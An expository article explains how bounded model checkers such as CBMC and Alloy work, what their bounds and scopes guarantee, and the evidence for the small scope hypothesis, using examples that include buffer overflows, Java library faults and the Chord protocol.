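# What bounded model checking guarantees, and what it leaves open, for software and for code written by language models

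## How a bounded model checker works

Bounded model checking is an automatic method for finding errors in programs, electronic circuits and designs. The user supplies a description of the system (for software, usually the source code), a precise statement that every behaviour should satisfy, and a bound on the search. The tool then searches every behaviour up to the bound for one that breaks the statement. If it finds one, it prints that behaviour step by step. If it finds none, then no behaviour up to the bound breaks the statement, but longer ones still may. Chip makers adopted the method first, followed by C programmers. Some people now apply it to code from language models, the AI systems behind chat assistants and coding tools.

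Bounded model checking derives from model checking, which dates from the early 1980s, when Edmund Clarke and Allen Emerson coined its name. Model checking covers more than testing because it considers every possible execution of the system, whereas a thousand tests run a program on only a thousand inputs. In *Bounded Model Checking*, Biere, Cimatti and colleagues (2003) caution that nobody can be sure a written specification fully captures what its writer meant. In their view, a system can therefore be said to satisfy its specification or not, but never to be "correct".

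### States, runs and properties

A *state* is a snapshot of the system at one moment. For a program, it consists of the value of every variable and the point execution has reached. A *transition* is a step from one state to the next. A *run* is a sequence of states that begins in an initial state and follows transitions from each state to the next. A *property* is a precise statement that every run should satisfy. A *specification* is the set of properties and input conditions that the tool checks the system against.

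Take a short C program:

```c
unsigned nondet_uint(void);
char buf[8];

void fill(unsigned n) {
    for (unsigned i = 0; i < n; i++)
        buf[i] = 'x';
}

int main(void) {
    unsigned n = nondet_uint();
    __CPROVER_assume(n <= 10);
    fill(n);
}
```

The function `fill` writes `n` bytes into an array of eight. C numbers array elements from 0, so the legal indexes are 0 to 7, but C does not prevent a write to index 8, which overwrites whatever comes next in memory. In *The C Bounded Model Checker*, Kroening, Schrammel and Tautschnig (2023) give an example of this kind of error, a login program that copies a typed name into a 16-byte buffer. A name of 16 characters leaves no room for the zero byte that marks the end of a C string. When they typed one in, the program printed the name followed by the password stored beside it. Their tool, CBMC, reported the underlying fault as a possible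 write to index 16.

In the eight-byte example, `main` is the *harness*, a small program that sets up the inputs, calls the code under check and states what must hold. The function `nondet_uint` has no body, and CBMC treats its result as any possible unsigned integer. The next line is a *precondition*, a condition on the inputs that CBMC assumes without testing. CBMC drops every run in which `n` exceeds 10, which leaves eleven possible inputs, 0 to 10. An assumption restricts only the checks that come after it in the program.

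This harness contains no property because CBMC can supply one. When bounds checking is on, CBMC adds an assertion at each array access that the index lies inside the array. It can also add checks for null pointers, division by zero, arithmetic overflow and several other common errors.

Real code also calls other code. Suppose `n` came from a function that reads a length from a network packet. The checker has no network, so the person writing the harness would replace that function with a *stub*, a simplified version that might just return an arbitrary number. CBMC includes replacements for common C library functions, and Kroening and colleagues note that these often allow more behaviours than the C standard prescribes, which is a cautious choice.

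"No write outside the buffer" is a *safety property*, so a finite run is enough to show a violation, such as one that ends in a write to index 8. A *liveness property* says that something eventually happens ("the loop ends"), and only an infinite run can violate it. A bounded search can still find such violations, because a run that returns to an earlier state can repeat the same steps forever. *Symbolic Model Checking without BDDs*, the 1999 paper by Biere, Cimatti and colleagues that introduced the method, begins with an example. A three-bit register should shift in zeros until it holds only zeros, but a design error makes it shift in ones. Two steps and a link back to an earlier state are enough to expose the error, because a register full of ones stays full of ones after every shift. CBMC's built-in checks all concern safety properties, for which the formula can omit the link back.

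### From program to formula

Bounded model checking turns the question "does some short run violate the property?" into a logical formula that is true for exactly those runs. Write $I(s)$ for "$s$ is an initial state", $T(s,s')$ for "the system can step from $s$ to $s'$", and $P(s)$ for "the property holds in $s$". In the buffer example, let one execution of the loop body count as one step, and let a state be the pair of values $i$ and $n$. Then:

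- $I$ requires $i = 0$ and $0 \le n \le 10$.
- $T$ requires that $n$ stays the same and that $i$ goes up by one if $i < n$. If $i$ has reached $n$ the loop is over, and $i$ stays the same too.
- $P$ requires $i \le 8$, because by the time $i$ is 9 the program has already written to index 8.

Next, lay $k$ steps end to end. Every moment gets its own copy of the variables, so that $s_0$ holds the values at the start, $s_1$ those after one step, and so on to $s_k$. The formula is

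$$I(s_0)\;\wedge\;T(s_0,s_1)\wedge T(s_1,s_2)\wedge\cdots\wedge T(s_{k-1},s_k)\;\wedge\;\bigl(\neg P(s_0)\vee\neg P(s_1)\vee\cdots\vee\neg P(s_k)\bigr)$$

where $\wedge$ means "and", $\vee$ means "or" and $\neg$ means "not". The first part makes the run start properly. The middle part, $k$ copies of the transition relation, makes each state follow from the one before. The bracket requires the property to fail in at least one of the states (there are $k+1$ of them, since $k$ steps join $k+1$ states). No input value appears anywhere. Choosing $n$ is left to the solver.

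A *SAT solver* is a program that decides whether some choice of true or false for each variable makes a logical formula true. If such a choice exists, the formula is *satisfiable* and the solver returns the values. Otherwise, the formula is *unsatisfiable*.

With $k = 8$, $i$ starts at 0 and rises by at most one per step, so it never passes 8. Every part of the bracket is therefore false for every permitted $n$, and the formula is unsatisfiable. With $k = 9$, $i$ can reach 9 if $n$ is at least 9, so the formula is satisfiable. The solver returns $n = 9$ or $n = 10$, together with a run in which the ninth execution of the loop body writes to index 8. These values are the *counterexample*, which the checker prints as a trace that a programmer can follow.

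Both checks used the same faulty program. An unsatisfiable formula rules out violations within $k$ steps, but a longer counterexample may exist. *A Survey of Automated Techniques for Formal Software Verification* (D'Silva, Kroening and Weissenbacher, 2008) therefore calls the method inconclusive in that case.

A model checker can try increasing values of $k$ instead of fixing one in advance. In the simplest version, described in *Formal Verification* (Tripakis, 2019), it tries $k = 0$, then $k = 1$, and so on up to some limit, and at each stage looks only for a violation in the last state. In the buffer example, the formulas for $k = 0$ to $k = 8$ have no solution, and the formula for $k = 9$ has one. Searching in this order also gives a counterexample of minimal length, which makes it easier to read. With CBMC, the user instead fixes the bound in advance, for all loops or loop by loop, and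 the tool builds one formula for the whole program.

#### What the solver receives

A SAT solver handles only Boolean variables, so the checker represents each number by its bits and each addition or comparison by the logic a circuit would use to compute it. This is laborious, but it preserves the quirks of machine arithmetic, such as overflow. Kroening and colleagues demonstrate it on a small absolute-value function that returns `-x` when `x` is negative. With overflow checking on, CBMC produced a formula with 221 variables and 203 clauses, and the solver took about four milliseconds to find the one bad input, −2147483648. That is the lowest signed 32-bit integer, and its positive counterpart is too large to fit. In an earlier run on the same function, with overflow checking off and no assertions in the code, CBMC generated no conditions to check and reported success.

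An *SMT solver* does the same job as a SAT solver but accepts formulas that contain arithmetic, arrays and the like without needing everything translated into single bits first.

The formula above is also a poor fit for a C program, because most of the program lies outside any given loop. D'Silva and colleagues point out that unrolling the whole program $k$ times produces a formula $k$ times the size of the program, much of it for code that could never execute at that step. CBMC instead copies only the loops. With a bound of five, as *Understanding Loop Unwinding* in CBMC's CProver manual shows, a loop becomes five nested copies of its body, each inside an `if` that tests the loop's condition. CBMC then gives each variable a new name at every assignment, so `i` becomes a series of separate values and the program becomes a list of equations. In `fill`, the write in the ninth copy happens only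 if $8 < n$, which the solver can satisfy with $n = 9$ or $n = 10$.

Some runs would continue past the last copy. Kroening and colleagues explain that CBMC by default assumes the loop has ended there, which drops those runs without warning. The user can instead ask for an *unwinding assertion*, a check that fails if any run would continue. In the buffer example with eight copies, the dropped runs are the two that matter, $n = 9$ and $n = 10$.

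Eight and nine in this example count executions of the loop body, but the limit that a user types may count something else. *What is loop unwinding?*, a guide for CBMC users, explains that the limit in `cbmc` is the number of times the program tests the loop condition, which is one more than the number of times it runs the body. It says that in a companion tool, `goto-instrument`, the limit is the number of body executions "for historical reasons". A loop that runs its body 100 times therefore needs a limit of 101 in `cbmc`.

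### Where the method came from

The first model checkers listed reachable states one by one, which limited them to systems with a few million states. That limit was low, because the number of states can double with every added bit of memory. *Symbolic* model checkers could handle larger systems because they processed whole sets of states at once, stored as binary decision diagrams (BDDs), which are compact graphs that represent true-or-false functions. With BDDs, researchers checked systems with more than $10^{20}$ states.

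BDDs can take up too much memory because they can grow exponentially, and their size depends heavily on the order of the variables. Finding a good order often took manual work, and for many systems no good order exists. In 1999 Biere and colleagues proposed replacing BDDs with a SAT solver, which does not need to store the set of reachable states. The solver is given a formula that encodes the search for a counterexample of limited length.

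Their first experiments used circuits on which BDDs are known to do badly, so the results exaggerate the new method's advantage, though it is still large. One task was to show that a 16-bit multiplier agreed with a reference design on each of its output bits. Of two versions of the BDD-based checker SMV, one was still working on the eighth bit after 17 hours, and the other needed more than a gigabyte of memory for the ninth. A SAT-style solver named PROVE checked all sixteen bits and the overflow flag in 1,066 seconds and never used more than 5 megabytes. On a circuit with a deliberate error, the new method found a counterexample within a second or so at every size they tried, while the better version of SMV took 1,429 seconds on the largest. For the correct version of the circuit, however, they knew of no limit on how long a counterexample might be, so they could report only that none existed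 at the lengths they tried, 5 and 10.

In 2003, Biere and colleagues wrote that bounded model checking beat BDDs when $k$ was small, typically no more than 60 to 80 cycles, and that a problem's difficulty for one technique correlated little with its difficulty for the other. By then, most of the relevant chip companies had adopted bounded model checking alongside their BDD-based tools.

### The main tools, and two kinds of bound

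Bounded model checking of software came soon after. D'Silva and colleagues trace it to a tool that Currie and others built in 2000 for assembly programs on signal processors. CBMC, which began at Carnegie Mellon University, was one of the first bounded model checkers for C. Its developers say thousands of programmers have used it, including on the Linux kernel. Their summary of its features lists one weakness, "limited support for unbounded verification".

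ESBMC is a closely related tool that relies on SMT solvers. *SMT-Based Bounded Model Checking for Embedded ANSI-C Software* (2009) describes an early version called ESW-CBMC, which kept CBMC's front end and replaced the later stages. According to the paper, pure SAT encodings produce very large formulas for complex expressions, grow with the size of the program's arrays, and discard structure that a solver could use when they translate the program into bits. CBMC can now call SMT solvers as well, so the two tools differ less than they did. Kani applies bounded model checking to Rust, a systems language with stronger built-in memory safety than C, and uses CBMC as its engine.

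Alloy checks designs, even if no code has been written for them. Its user describes kinds of object and the rules that relate them, such as users, documents and who may open which documents, and Alloy translates the description into a formula for a SAT solver. In Alloy, the bound is called the *scope*, and it limits how many objects of each kind may exist.

Alloy's bound limits the number of objects, whereas a code checker's bound, as in the buffer example, limits the length of a run. With a scope of three users and three documents, Alloy examines every arrangement of up to three of each but misses any fault that takes four users to produce. A code checker with a bound of eight loop iterations misses a fault on the ninth, however few objects the program handles.

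Checks on code often limit both the size of the input and the length of the run, and the size limit is easy to miss because it is set in the harness. In the buffer example, "at most 10" limits the input and "eight executions of the loop body" limits the run. The CBMC guide recommends using the same constant for both. If the constant is 100, the harness requires the buffer's length to be less than 100, and the command line sets 100 as the unwinding limit for the loop that fills the buffer. The search is then deep enough for the largest permitted buffer, so the result covers every run of that loop for buffers of fewer than 100 bytes.

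CBMC can limit the number of instructions along a path as well as the number of loop iterations. Its manual suggests the instruction limit for cases where loop limits give the user too little control over the size of the formula. A small bound restricts the check to short runs, but it lets the checker handle larger programs. SATURN, an early checker for C, unwound each loop at most twice, which let its developers analyse the entire Linux kernel for two kinds of error.

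### What a check can return

The first possible outcome is a counterexample. The tool reports which property failed and, on request, prints the run that leads to the failure, with the value of each variable along the way. For `fill` with nine executions of the loop body, the run would show a value of `n`, nine passes through the loop and a write to `buf[8]`. D'Silva and colleagues remark that in practice counterexamples are often more useful to users than proofs of correctness.

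The second is a clean result, the report that no counterexample exists within the bound and under the stated assumptions. CBMC prints it as "VERIFICATION SUCCESSFUL", a message that includes neither the bound nor the assumptions. The result would be clean for `fill` with eight executions of the loop body and no unwinding assertion. A clean result does prove the property for all runs if the bound is large enough, but eight is too small for this program. The smallest sufficient bound is called the *completeness threshold*.

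The third is no verdict. Solving these formulas can take exponential time, and raising $k$ makes them longer, so at some point the solver runs out of time or memory. When Kroening and colleagues compared 22 versions of CBMC, they allowed 900 seconds and 15 gigabytes of memory for each problem. A check can also stall before the solver starts. The CBMC guide gives the example of the loop `for(int i = 0; i < 5; i += step)`, where `step` is never assigned a value. CBMC cannot work out when such a loop ends, so unless the user sets a limit, it keeps unwinding the loop until someone stops it. A checker can also fail to produce a formula at all. CBMC aborts if it finds inconsistent types, and any checker can encounter a language feature or library call it cannot translate.

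A run that times out establishes nothing about the property. In an automated pipeline, a script that checks only for reported violations will count the timeout as a clean result.

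## Alloy's scope and the small scope hypothesis

Daniel Jackson led the development at MIT of Alloy, a language for describing designs, and the Alloy Analyzer, the tool that checks them. In *Alloy* (2019), an article for a general computing readership, he explains that Alloy's logic is too expressive for any algorithm to settle every question written in it. A tool designer can respond by weakening the language, asking the user to help with proofs, or limiting the search. Jackson limited the search, and he describes the result as "running all small tests".

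### Describing a design and questioning it

An Alloy description begins with *signatures*, each of which introduces a kind of object. The fields inside a signature are *relations*, which link objects to other objects. A *fact* is a constraint that every arrangement must satisfy, and an *assertion* is a claim that the designer expects to follow from the facts. A *world* is one particular arrangement of objects and links that satisfies the facts. Here is a complete description of some nodes that point to one another:

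```alloy
sig Node { next: one Node }

fact OnePredecessor {
  all n: Node | one next.n
}

assert SixStepsReturn {
  all n: Node | n.next.next.next.next.next.next = n
}

run {} for 3
check SixStepsReturn for 3
```

The first line gives every node exactly one successor. The dot follows a relation, so `n.next` is the successor of `n`, while `next.n` follows the relation backwards and yields the nodes whose successor is `n`. The fact requires exactly one such node for each `n`, so every node also has exactly one predecessor. The assertion is that following `next` six times from any node leads back to that node.

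The last two lines are commands, and `for 3` sets the scope. With `run`, Alloy looks for a world that meets any extra condition the user puts between the braces. With `check`, it looks for a world in which the assertion is false. If the user leaves out the scope, Alloy allows up to three objects of each kind.

A designer needs both commands because a description can have too few facts or too many. An Alloy description with no facts allows everything, and each fact removes some worlds. With too few facts, `check` may return a world that the real system could never produce. Jackson's model of a web browser at first allowed a request to be embedded in its own response, and he had to add a fact to exclude this.

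Too many facts rule out worlds that the designer cares about, and if no worlds are left, every `check` passes. Jackson (2001), in an earlier paper also called *Alloy*, gives the example of a file system model in which the designer mistakenly requires every object to be listed in some directory. The root directory has no parent, so it cannot be listed anywhere, and no file system can satisfy the description. A search for any world that satisfies it finds none, which exposes the mistake. As Jackson points out, this result covers only worlds with at most three objects, three directory entries and three names.

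### From relations to yes-or-no variables

To search for a world with three nodes, Alloy gives the nodes arbitrary names, say 0, 1 and 2, and creates one yes-or-no variable for each ordered pair. The variable $x_{ij}$ is true if `next` leads from node $i$ to node $j$. Three nodes make nine ordered pairs, so there are nine variables and $2^9 = 512$ candidate relations. In general, $n$ nodes need $n^2$ variables and allow $2^{n^2}$ candidates. (A few more variables record which nodes exist, because a scope of three also allows worlds with fewer.)

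The facts become constraints on these variables. Node 0 has exactly one successor if at least one of $x_{00}$, $x_{01}$ and $x_{02}$ is true and no two of them are. To express two steps along `next`, Alloy needs a formula for "some node $j$ lies between $i$ and $k$":

$$y_{ik} = (x_{i0}\wedge x_{0k})\vee(x_{i1}\wedge x_{1k})\vee(x_{i2}\wedge x_{2k})$$

Repeating the construction gives a formula for six steps. For `check`, Alloy adds the negation of the assertion, that six steps from some node do not lead back to it. It then passes the formula to a SAT solver and translates any solution back into a picture of nodes and arrows.

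The numbers grow quickly, although the facts rule out nearly all the candidates:

| Nodes | Variables | Candidate relations | Satisfy the facts | Also break the six-step claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | 16 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 9 | 512 | 6 | 0 |
| 4 | 16 | 65,536 | 24 | 6 |
| 5 | 25 | 33,554,432 | 120 | 54 |

A realistic design has several relations, and the number of possible states is the product of the number of candidates for each. Jackson calculates that five such relations in a scope of five allow about $10^{37}$ states. Trying a billion per second would take many times the age of the universe. A SAT solver usually needs to search only a tiny part of that space. Alloy helps it by adding constraints that exclude worlds that differ only in the names of their objects. For instance, the six failing relations on four nodes are all the same ring with different labels.

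Even so, the growth in candidates keeps scopes small. In 2001 Jackson's tool could handle 10 to 20 relations and sets in a scope of three to five. Solvers have improved, but an extra binary relation still multiplies the number of candidates by 512 in a scope of three and by 33 million in a scope of five.

### A false claim for every scope

The six-step claim is false, but a check at Alloy's default scope does not reveal this. Because every node has one successor and one predecessor, the arrows always form separate rings. The default scope allows up to three nodes, so each ring has one, two or three members. Six is a multiple of all three numbers, so six steps from any node lead back to it, and `check` finds no counterexample. With four nodes, Alloy can build a ring of four, where six steps go once round and then two nodes further, ending opposite the start.

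A user who raises the scope to six would catch this error, but would miss the error in a similar claim about 60 steps instead of six. That claim holds in every world of up to six nodes, because 60 is a multiple of every number from 1 to 6. It fails at seven nodes, where 60 steps go eight times round a ring of seven and then four nodes further.

The same construction works for any scope $n$. If $L$ is the least common multiple of the numbers from 1 to $n$, the claim that $L$ steps always return to the start holds in every world of up to $n$ nodes. It is false on a ring of $L+1$ nodes, because $L$ is not a multiple of $L+1$. So at every scope some false claim passes the check, and no single scope is safe for all designs.

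For some restricted kinds of problem, a tool can work out a safe scope for each design, because a *small model theorem* guarantees that if a counterexample exists, a small one does too. There is no general method, however. Oetsch, Prischink and colleagues (2012), in *On the Small-Scope Hypothesis for Testing Answer-Set Programs*, studied a simple kind of logic program, a list of if-then rules without negation. They proved that no algorithm can take such a program and a number $n$ and always decide whether passing every test of scope $n$ guarantees that the program is correct.

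### The hypothesis and the evidence for it

Alloy's users rely instead on the *small scope hypothesis*, which Jackson states as "most bugs can be demonstrated with small counterexamples". This is an empirical hypothesis about the mistakes people make. The 60-step claim, which was constructed to defeat a particular scope, does not refute it, because the hypothesis is only about most bugs.

Jackson's evidence is that many Alloy case studies repeated their analysis in several scopes and found afterwards that a small one would have exposed every bug they discovered. In one such study, a group at UC Berkeley and Stanford modelled five web security mechanisms on top of a shared library of 2,000 lines of Alloy. They confirmed two known vulnerabilities and discovered three new ones, all in a scope of eight and within two minutes. But a bug that needs a scope of 20 would not appear among the discovered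 bugs, so we cannot tell from this evidence how many such bugs remain.

A scope can also be small and still be too small. Jackson's 2019 article works through a simplified version of one of the Berkeley and Stanford models. It concerns an attack in which a malicious page makes the user's browser send a request to a site where the user is logged in. As a defence, the browser labels each request with the server it originated from, and the site rejects requests with a foreign label. Alloy found a way round the defence in 30 milliseconds:

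- The user's browser asks the good server for a page.
- The page that comes back contains a request to a bad server.
- The browser sends that request, labelled as originating from the good server.
- The bad server answers with a redirect to the good server.
- The browser follows the redirect, and the new request keeps the good server's label.

The good server accepts the last request, although the bad server caused it. Jackson ran this check in a scope of five, and the attack uses five messages. He would have found no attack in a scope of four, because no shorter chain works in his model. The request to the bad server must come from a page, and that page must be the response to an earlier request.

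#### Planting faults on purpose

Researchers can avoid the gap in the case studies by planting the faults themselves, since they then know how many there are to find. Andoni and others did this in a 2002 draft, *Evaluating the "Small Scope Hypothesis"*, and Marinov, Andoni and colleagues gave a fuller report in *An Evaluation of Exhaustive Testing for Data Structures* (2003). They used ten Java data structures, including linked lists, search trees, heaps and hash sets. For each, they generated 205 to 297 *mutants*, copies of the code with a small deliberate error such as `<=` in place of `<` or one variable in place of another.

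They then generated every valid input up to a given scope and ran the original and the mutants on all of them. For a search tree, a scope of three means at most three nodes and three possible values. That allows 15 trees, and trying to remove each of the three values from each tree gives 45 inputs. A mutant counted as caught if its output differed from the original's, if it damaged the data structure, or if it ran out of time or memory. The experiment ran real code and used no solver, but it tests the same hypothesis because it covers every valid input within a scope.

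The largest reported scope was five for three of the structures and seven for the other seven. At those scopes, the inputs caught more than 90 percent of the mutants for eight of the ten structures, with a high of 99.6 percent for linked lists. The two exceptions were a Fibonacci heap (88.9 percent) and a tree-based map (89.8 percent). Some mutants behave exactly like the original, so no input can catch them. Marinov and colleagues inspected some of the surviving mutants of the Fibonacci heap and found that all of those behaved exactly like the original. They had not written the map themselves and could not establish the same for every surviving mutant of it that they inspected, but a scope of eight caught none of the remaining mutants.

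One mutant shows how a fault can lie just outside a scope. It changes the body of a loop in the code that removes a value from a search tree. On trees of up to four nodes, the loop body runs at most once, and the mutant behaves correctly. On a certain tree of five nodes, the original loop body runs twice, but the mutant loops forever.

Marinov and colleagues also tested whether a random sample of larger inputs would catch more mutants than the complete set of smaller ones. They drew each sample from the larger scope, with as many inputs as the scope below contained in total. The random samples caught fewer mutants for five structures, the same share for three and more for two. This supports searching a small scope completely, though the advantage is modest.

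Oetsch and colleagues repeated the experiment in answer-set programming, where a program states the rules of a problem and a solver finds the solutions. They used 20 programs from a solver competition, with up to 300 mutants of each. Their scope is the number of distinct constants in an input, for example the nodes and colours in a graph-colouring problem. These are the shares of mutants they caught in four of the programs:

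| Program | Scope and share caught | Next scope | Next scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reachability in a graph | 1: 25% | 2: 96% | 3: 100% |
| Graph colouring | 2: 22% | 3: 43% | 4: 95% |
| Labyrinth puzzle | 6: 6% | 7: 7% | 8: 94% |
| Sokoban puzzle | 6: 84% | 7: 84% | 8: 94% |

Small scopes catch most of the planted faults here too, but someone who stopped at a scope of seven for the labyrinth would have missed nearly all of them. The share of labyrinth faults caught was flat from six to seven, then rose sharply at the next scope. The Sokoban figure was also flat from six to seven and then rose again. A catching rate that has stopped rising is therefore weak evidence that no faults remain, although Oetsch and colleagues used it as a hint, together with manual checks of surviving mutants.

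They also suggest choosing a starting scope by adding the number of constants already in the program to the largest number of distinct variables in any one rule. Every program they tested needed a scope larger than this sum, but by at most a few constants. The method makes sense for rules, since a rule with four variables may need four different objects before its error shows, but it has no obvious counterpart for a C program.

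The mutants in both experiments are mistakes in individual operators, variables and rules, in code that mostly handles a structure of ten elements much as it handles one of a million. So the results provide little evidence about faults that appear only when a program reaches some numerical limit.

### Faults that need enormous inputs

Two well-known faults in Java's standard library are of exactly this kind. Joshua Bloch described one of them in 2006 in *Nearly All Binary Searches and Mergesorts Are Broken*. Binary search looks up a value in a sorted array by repeatedly comparing it with the middle element of the part still under consideration. Bloch's own version for Java computed the middle position like this:

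```java
int mid = (low + high) / 2;
```

A Java `int` cannot exceed $2^{31}-1$, and a larger sum wraps round to a negative number. The program then tries to read a negative array position and crashes. In an array of $n$ elements, the largest sum the search can form is $2(n-1)$, which exceeds the limit only when $n$ is greater than $2^{30}$, about a billion. The fault went unnoticed in the Java library for about nine years.

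The other fault was in TimSort, which Java uses to sort arrays of objects. De Gouw and others reported it in 2015 in *OpenJDK's java.utils.Collection.sort() Is Broken*, after trying to prove the code correct. TimSort divides an array into stretches that are already in order, keeps a list of their lengths, and merges neighbouring stretches. It is supposed to keep each length in the list greater than the next two added together. The lengths then grow so fast from the end of the list to its beginning that even a huge array needs only a short list, so the Java library used a list of fixed size.

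The merging code checked the rule only near the end of the list. If the lengths are 120, 80, 25, 20 and 30, the last three break the rule, so TimSort merges 25 and 20, which leaves 120, 80, 45 and 30. The last three lengths now follow the rule and the code stops, but the first three break it because 120 is less than 80 plus 45. If this happens often enough, the list outgrows the space reserved for it and the program crashes. De Gouw and others triggered the crash with an array of 67,108,864 ($2^{26}$) elements.

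No practical scope comes near either number if a scope counts array elements. These faults don't refute the hypothesis, which allows exceptions, but they were in some of the most heavily used code in the world. As with the eight-byte buffer in the earlier C example, each fault depends on a fixed quantity in the program, such as the width of an integer or the length of a list, and an input must be large enough to exceed it. A check with a scope below that quantity will always miss the fault.

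The size of the smallest counterexample also depends on which property the user checks and how they model the system. The broken rule in TimSort shows up with five stretches and 275 elements, whereas the crash needs 67 million. A designer who had modelled only the list of lengths and asserted the rule could have found the error with a list of five. If integers had four bits and a maximum of 7, Bloch's sum would overflow in an array of five elements. A tool that limits loop iterations but not array size needs only two passes through the loop to find the overflow, because in an array of the greatest possible length the sum can overflow on the second pass. But to choose such a model or property, someone must already suspect where the error is.

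### Chord

The best-known success of a small scope concerns Chord, a protocol that lets computers in a peer-to-peer network find one another and look up data without a central server. Each member has a numerical identifier and keeps pointers to the members that follow it in numerical order, and these pointers form a ring. Members may join or fail at any time, and the others run a maintenance routine to repair their pointers. The central claim made for the protocol is that once members stop joining and failing, the routine eventually makes all the pointers correct.

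According to Jackson, the original paper on the Chord protocol is one of the most widely cited in computer science, and it gave the protocol's simplicity as a reason to trust that it was correct. Chord's designers also claimed to have proved it correct. Pamela Zave, then a researcher at AT&T, built a small model of Chord in Alloy. *Using Lightweight Modeling To Understand Chord* (Zave 2012) presents counterexamples from the Alloy Analyzer in which the ring fails to recover. The published claims included seven *invariants*, properties that should hold in every state the network can reach. Zave's summary of the work, *How to Make Chord Correct*, states that none of the seven is an invariant. Some of the violations need only three nodes, yet they had gone unnoticed for about ten years.

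This is strong support for the small scope hypothesis, because small networks were enough for the refutation and the flaws occurred in a real design, where nobody had planted them. The errors were subtle because they depended on an unlucky order of joins, failures and repairs, but an exhaustive search of small networks covers every order within its limits.

Repairing Chord took longer than refuting it. *How to Make Chord Correct* (2015), Zave's first full account of a repaired version, explains that the proof needs an *inductive invariant* as well as correct operations. Such an invariant is a statement that is true at the start and that every possible step preserves, so it remains true after any number of steps. The network must therefore start in a state that satisfies it.

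This statement was hard to find. The properties that Chord obviously needs all concern the ring (there is one, there is only one, and its members are in order), but some members are attached to the ring and have not yet joined it, and ring membership changes as the pointers change. Zave's intermediate solution assumed a permanent core of members that never leave, whose size is one more than the number of successors each member tracks. She used Alloy to enumerate every case of that version with up to nine nodes and successor lists of up to three entries. A permanent core is expensive to provide in practice, and her later version does without one.

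Recent versions of Alloy can describe behaviour over time, and users then limit the number of steps as well as the number of objects. An inductive invariant removes the limit on steps but not the limit on objects. *Inductive invariants*, a chapter of the online guide Practical Alloy, demonstrates this on a design for sharing files. Instead of exploring long runs, Alloy checks that the invariant holds in the initial state and that no single step can break it. This check covers runs of any length with up to ten objects of each kind, and it takes less than a second, more than 100 times faster than the original check.

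The same is true of the repaired Chord. Zave gave two independent proofs that it works. In one, Alloy automatically checks the necessary statements for networks of bounded size. The other is an argument about the invariant that she worked out by hand, and it applies to networks of any size. Its central idea is a *principal* member, one that no other member's list skips over. If each member keeps track of $r$ successors, its list has $r+1$ entries, counting itself. The invariant requires at least $r+1$ principal members and forbids duplicates in a list.

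The part of the proof showing that every list is in numerical order replaces a search with an argument that doesn't depend on the size of the network. If a list were out of order, a segment of it would wrap right round the ring. That segment would contain at least $r+1$ principal members, because no list may skip one. The members at its two ends cannot be principal, because part of the list skips them, so the segment would have at least $r+3$ entries. This is impossible because the whole list has only $r+1$.

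This step, as printed in the 2017 journal article, needed a correction, which Zave has published on her website. The correction changes the argument but not the protocol. The automated proof does not rely on this step, but it covers only networks up to the size Alloy could check. For larger networks, Zave's result depends on the written proof.

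## When a counterexample is a real fault

Zave's three-node counterexamples count against Chord only because her Alloy description follows the published protocol. If she had described a repair step wrongly, Alloy might have found a failure that no real network could produce. A counterexample shows only that the encoded system violates the encoded property. The encoded system is whatever the tool translated into a formula, and for code it includes the harness, the stubs and the tool's model of how the programming language works.

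A *false alarm* is a counterexample that the real system cannot produce in its intended use. For a counterexample to be a real fault, four conditions must hold:

- The inputs can occur. In the buffer example, the harness lets `fill` write up to 10 bytes into an array of eight. If the real program never asks for more than 8, the counterexample with $n = 9$ is a false alarm.
- The stubs return only what the real functions return. Suppose `n` comes from a function that reads a packet's length and cuts anything above 8 down to 8. A stub that returns an arbitrary number loses that limit.
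- The encoding matches the language. A tool that gave Java's `int` 16 bits instead of 32 would report that 32,767 plus 1 is negative, although Java computes it correctly.
- The property is one that the program's owner wants. CBMC can report every overflow of an unsigned integer, but C defines the result of such an overflow, and many hash functions rely on it.

The last condition affects how people set up checks. *Agentic Model Checking* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes BMC-Agent, a system in which language models prepare checks for CBMC and similar tools. BMC-Agent selects the optional checks separately for each function, because running all of them on every function would make the real violations hard to find among the other reports.

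### Integers in Alloy

Alloy's counterexamples are more dependable than this list might suggest, at least as statements about the design as the user wrote it. *Preventing Arithmetic Overflows in Alloy* (Milicevic and Jackson, 2012) explains why. If two relations link objects from a set of three, then their union, their intersection and any chain of links through them also stay within those three objects. A formula built from such operations therefore means the same in a scope of three as it does with no limit. The ring of four nodes that refuted the six-step claim remains a valid ring whatever the scope.

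Arithmetic doesn't have this property, because the sum of two numbers in a range can fall outside the range. Alloy represents integers with a fixed number of bits, which the user sets as part of the scope. With three bits, the integers run from −4 to 3. By default, sums wrap round, so 3 plus 1 is −4. If a user checks that the sum of two positive integers is always positive, Alloy returns this case as a counterexample. The size of a four-element set also becomes −4, so Alloy finds a counterexample to the claim that every non-empty set has a size above zero.

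Few designers would check either claim, but many rely on them without saying so. Milicevic and Jackson modelled Prim's algorithm, which picks edges that connect all the nodes of a graph at the lowest total weight. They asked Alloy for connecting edges with a lower total than the algorithm's choice, and Alloy found some, even though the algorithm is correct. In every counterexample, the total weight of the rival edges had exceeded the largest available integer and wrapped round to a smaller one. With the five-bit integers they used, which run from −16 to 15, weights of 15 and 1 add up to −16. Excluding negative totals would not solve the problem, because a sum can wrap back to a positive number, as when 15, 15 and 3 add up to 1.

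Since version 4.2, Alloy has had a "Forbid Overflows" option. With it on, claims about all integers and searches for some integer consider only those for which the arithmetic stays in range. The false alarms about Prim's algorithm then disappear. The option need not slow the analysis down. On a model of a flash file system, it cut the total time from almost 12 hours to about 8, although the net saving came from a single check.

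However, the user must know about the option. Alloy silently wraps overflowing numbers without it, according to the documentation of the *integer* module. The option also has a drawback, which is that Alloy skips cases without reporting them. With four-bit integers, whose maximum is 7, Alloy finds no counterexample to the claim that 4 plus 5 equals 6 plus 3, or to the claim that they differ, because both sums are out of range and Alloy skips the case. In *Option to prevent overflows*, a discussion on Alloy's user forum, one participant calls the missing solutions "extremely puzzling" and would prefer an error message.

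Neither setting is right for every model. Java's integers do wrap round on overflow, as described in the tutorial for OpenJML, a verification tool for Java. Someone who modelled Bloch's binary search in Alloy would want to allow overflow, because the overflow is the fault and forbidding it would remove the cases that reveal it.

### Objects that the scope leaves out

Alloy's other kind of false alarm involves no arithmetic. Cunha, in *An introduction to Alloy*, gives an example much like this one:

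```alloy
sig Elem {}
sig Group { members: set Elem }

check {
  all a, b: Group | some c: Group |
    c.members = a.members + b.members
}
```

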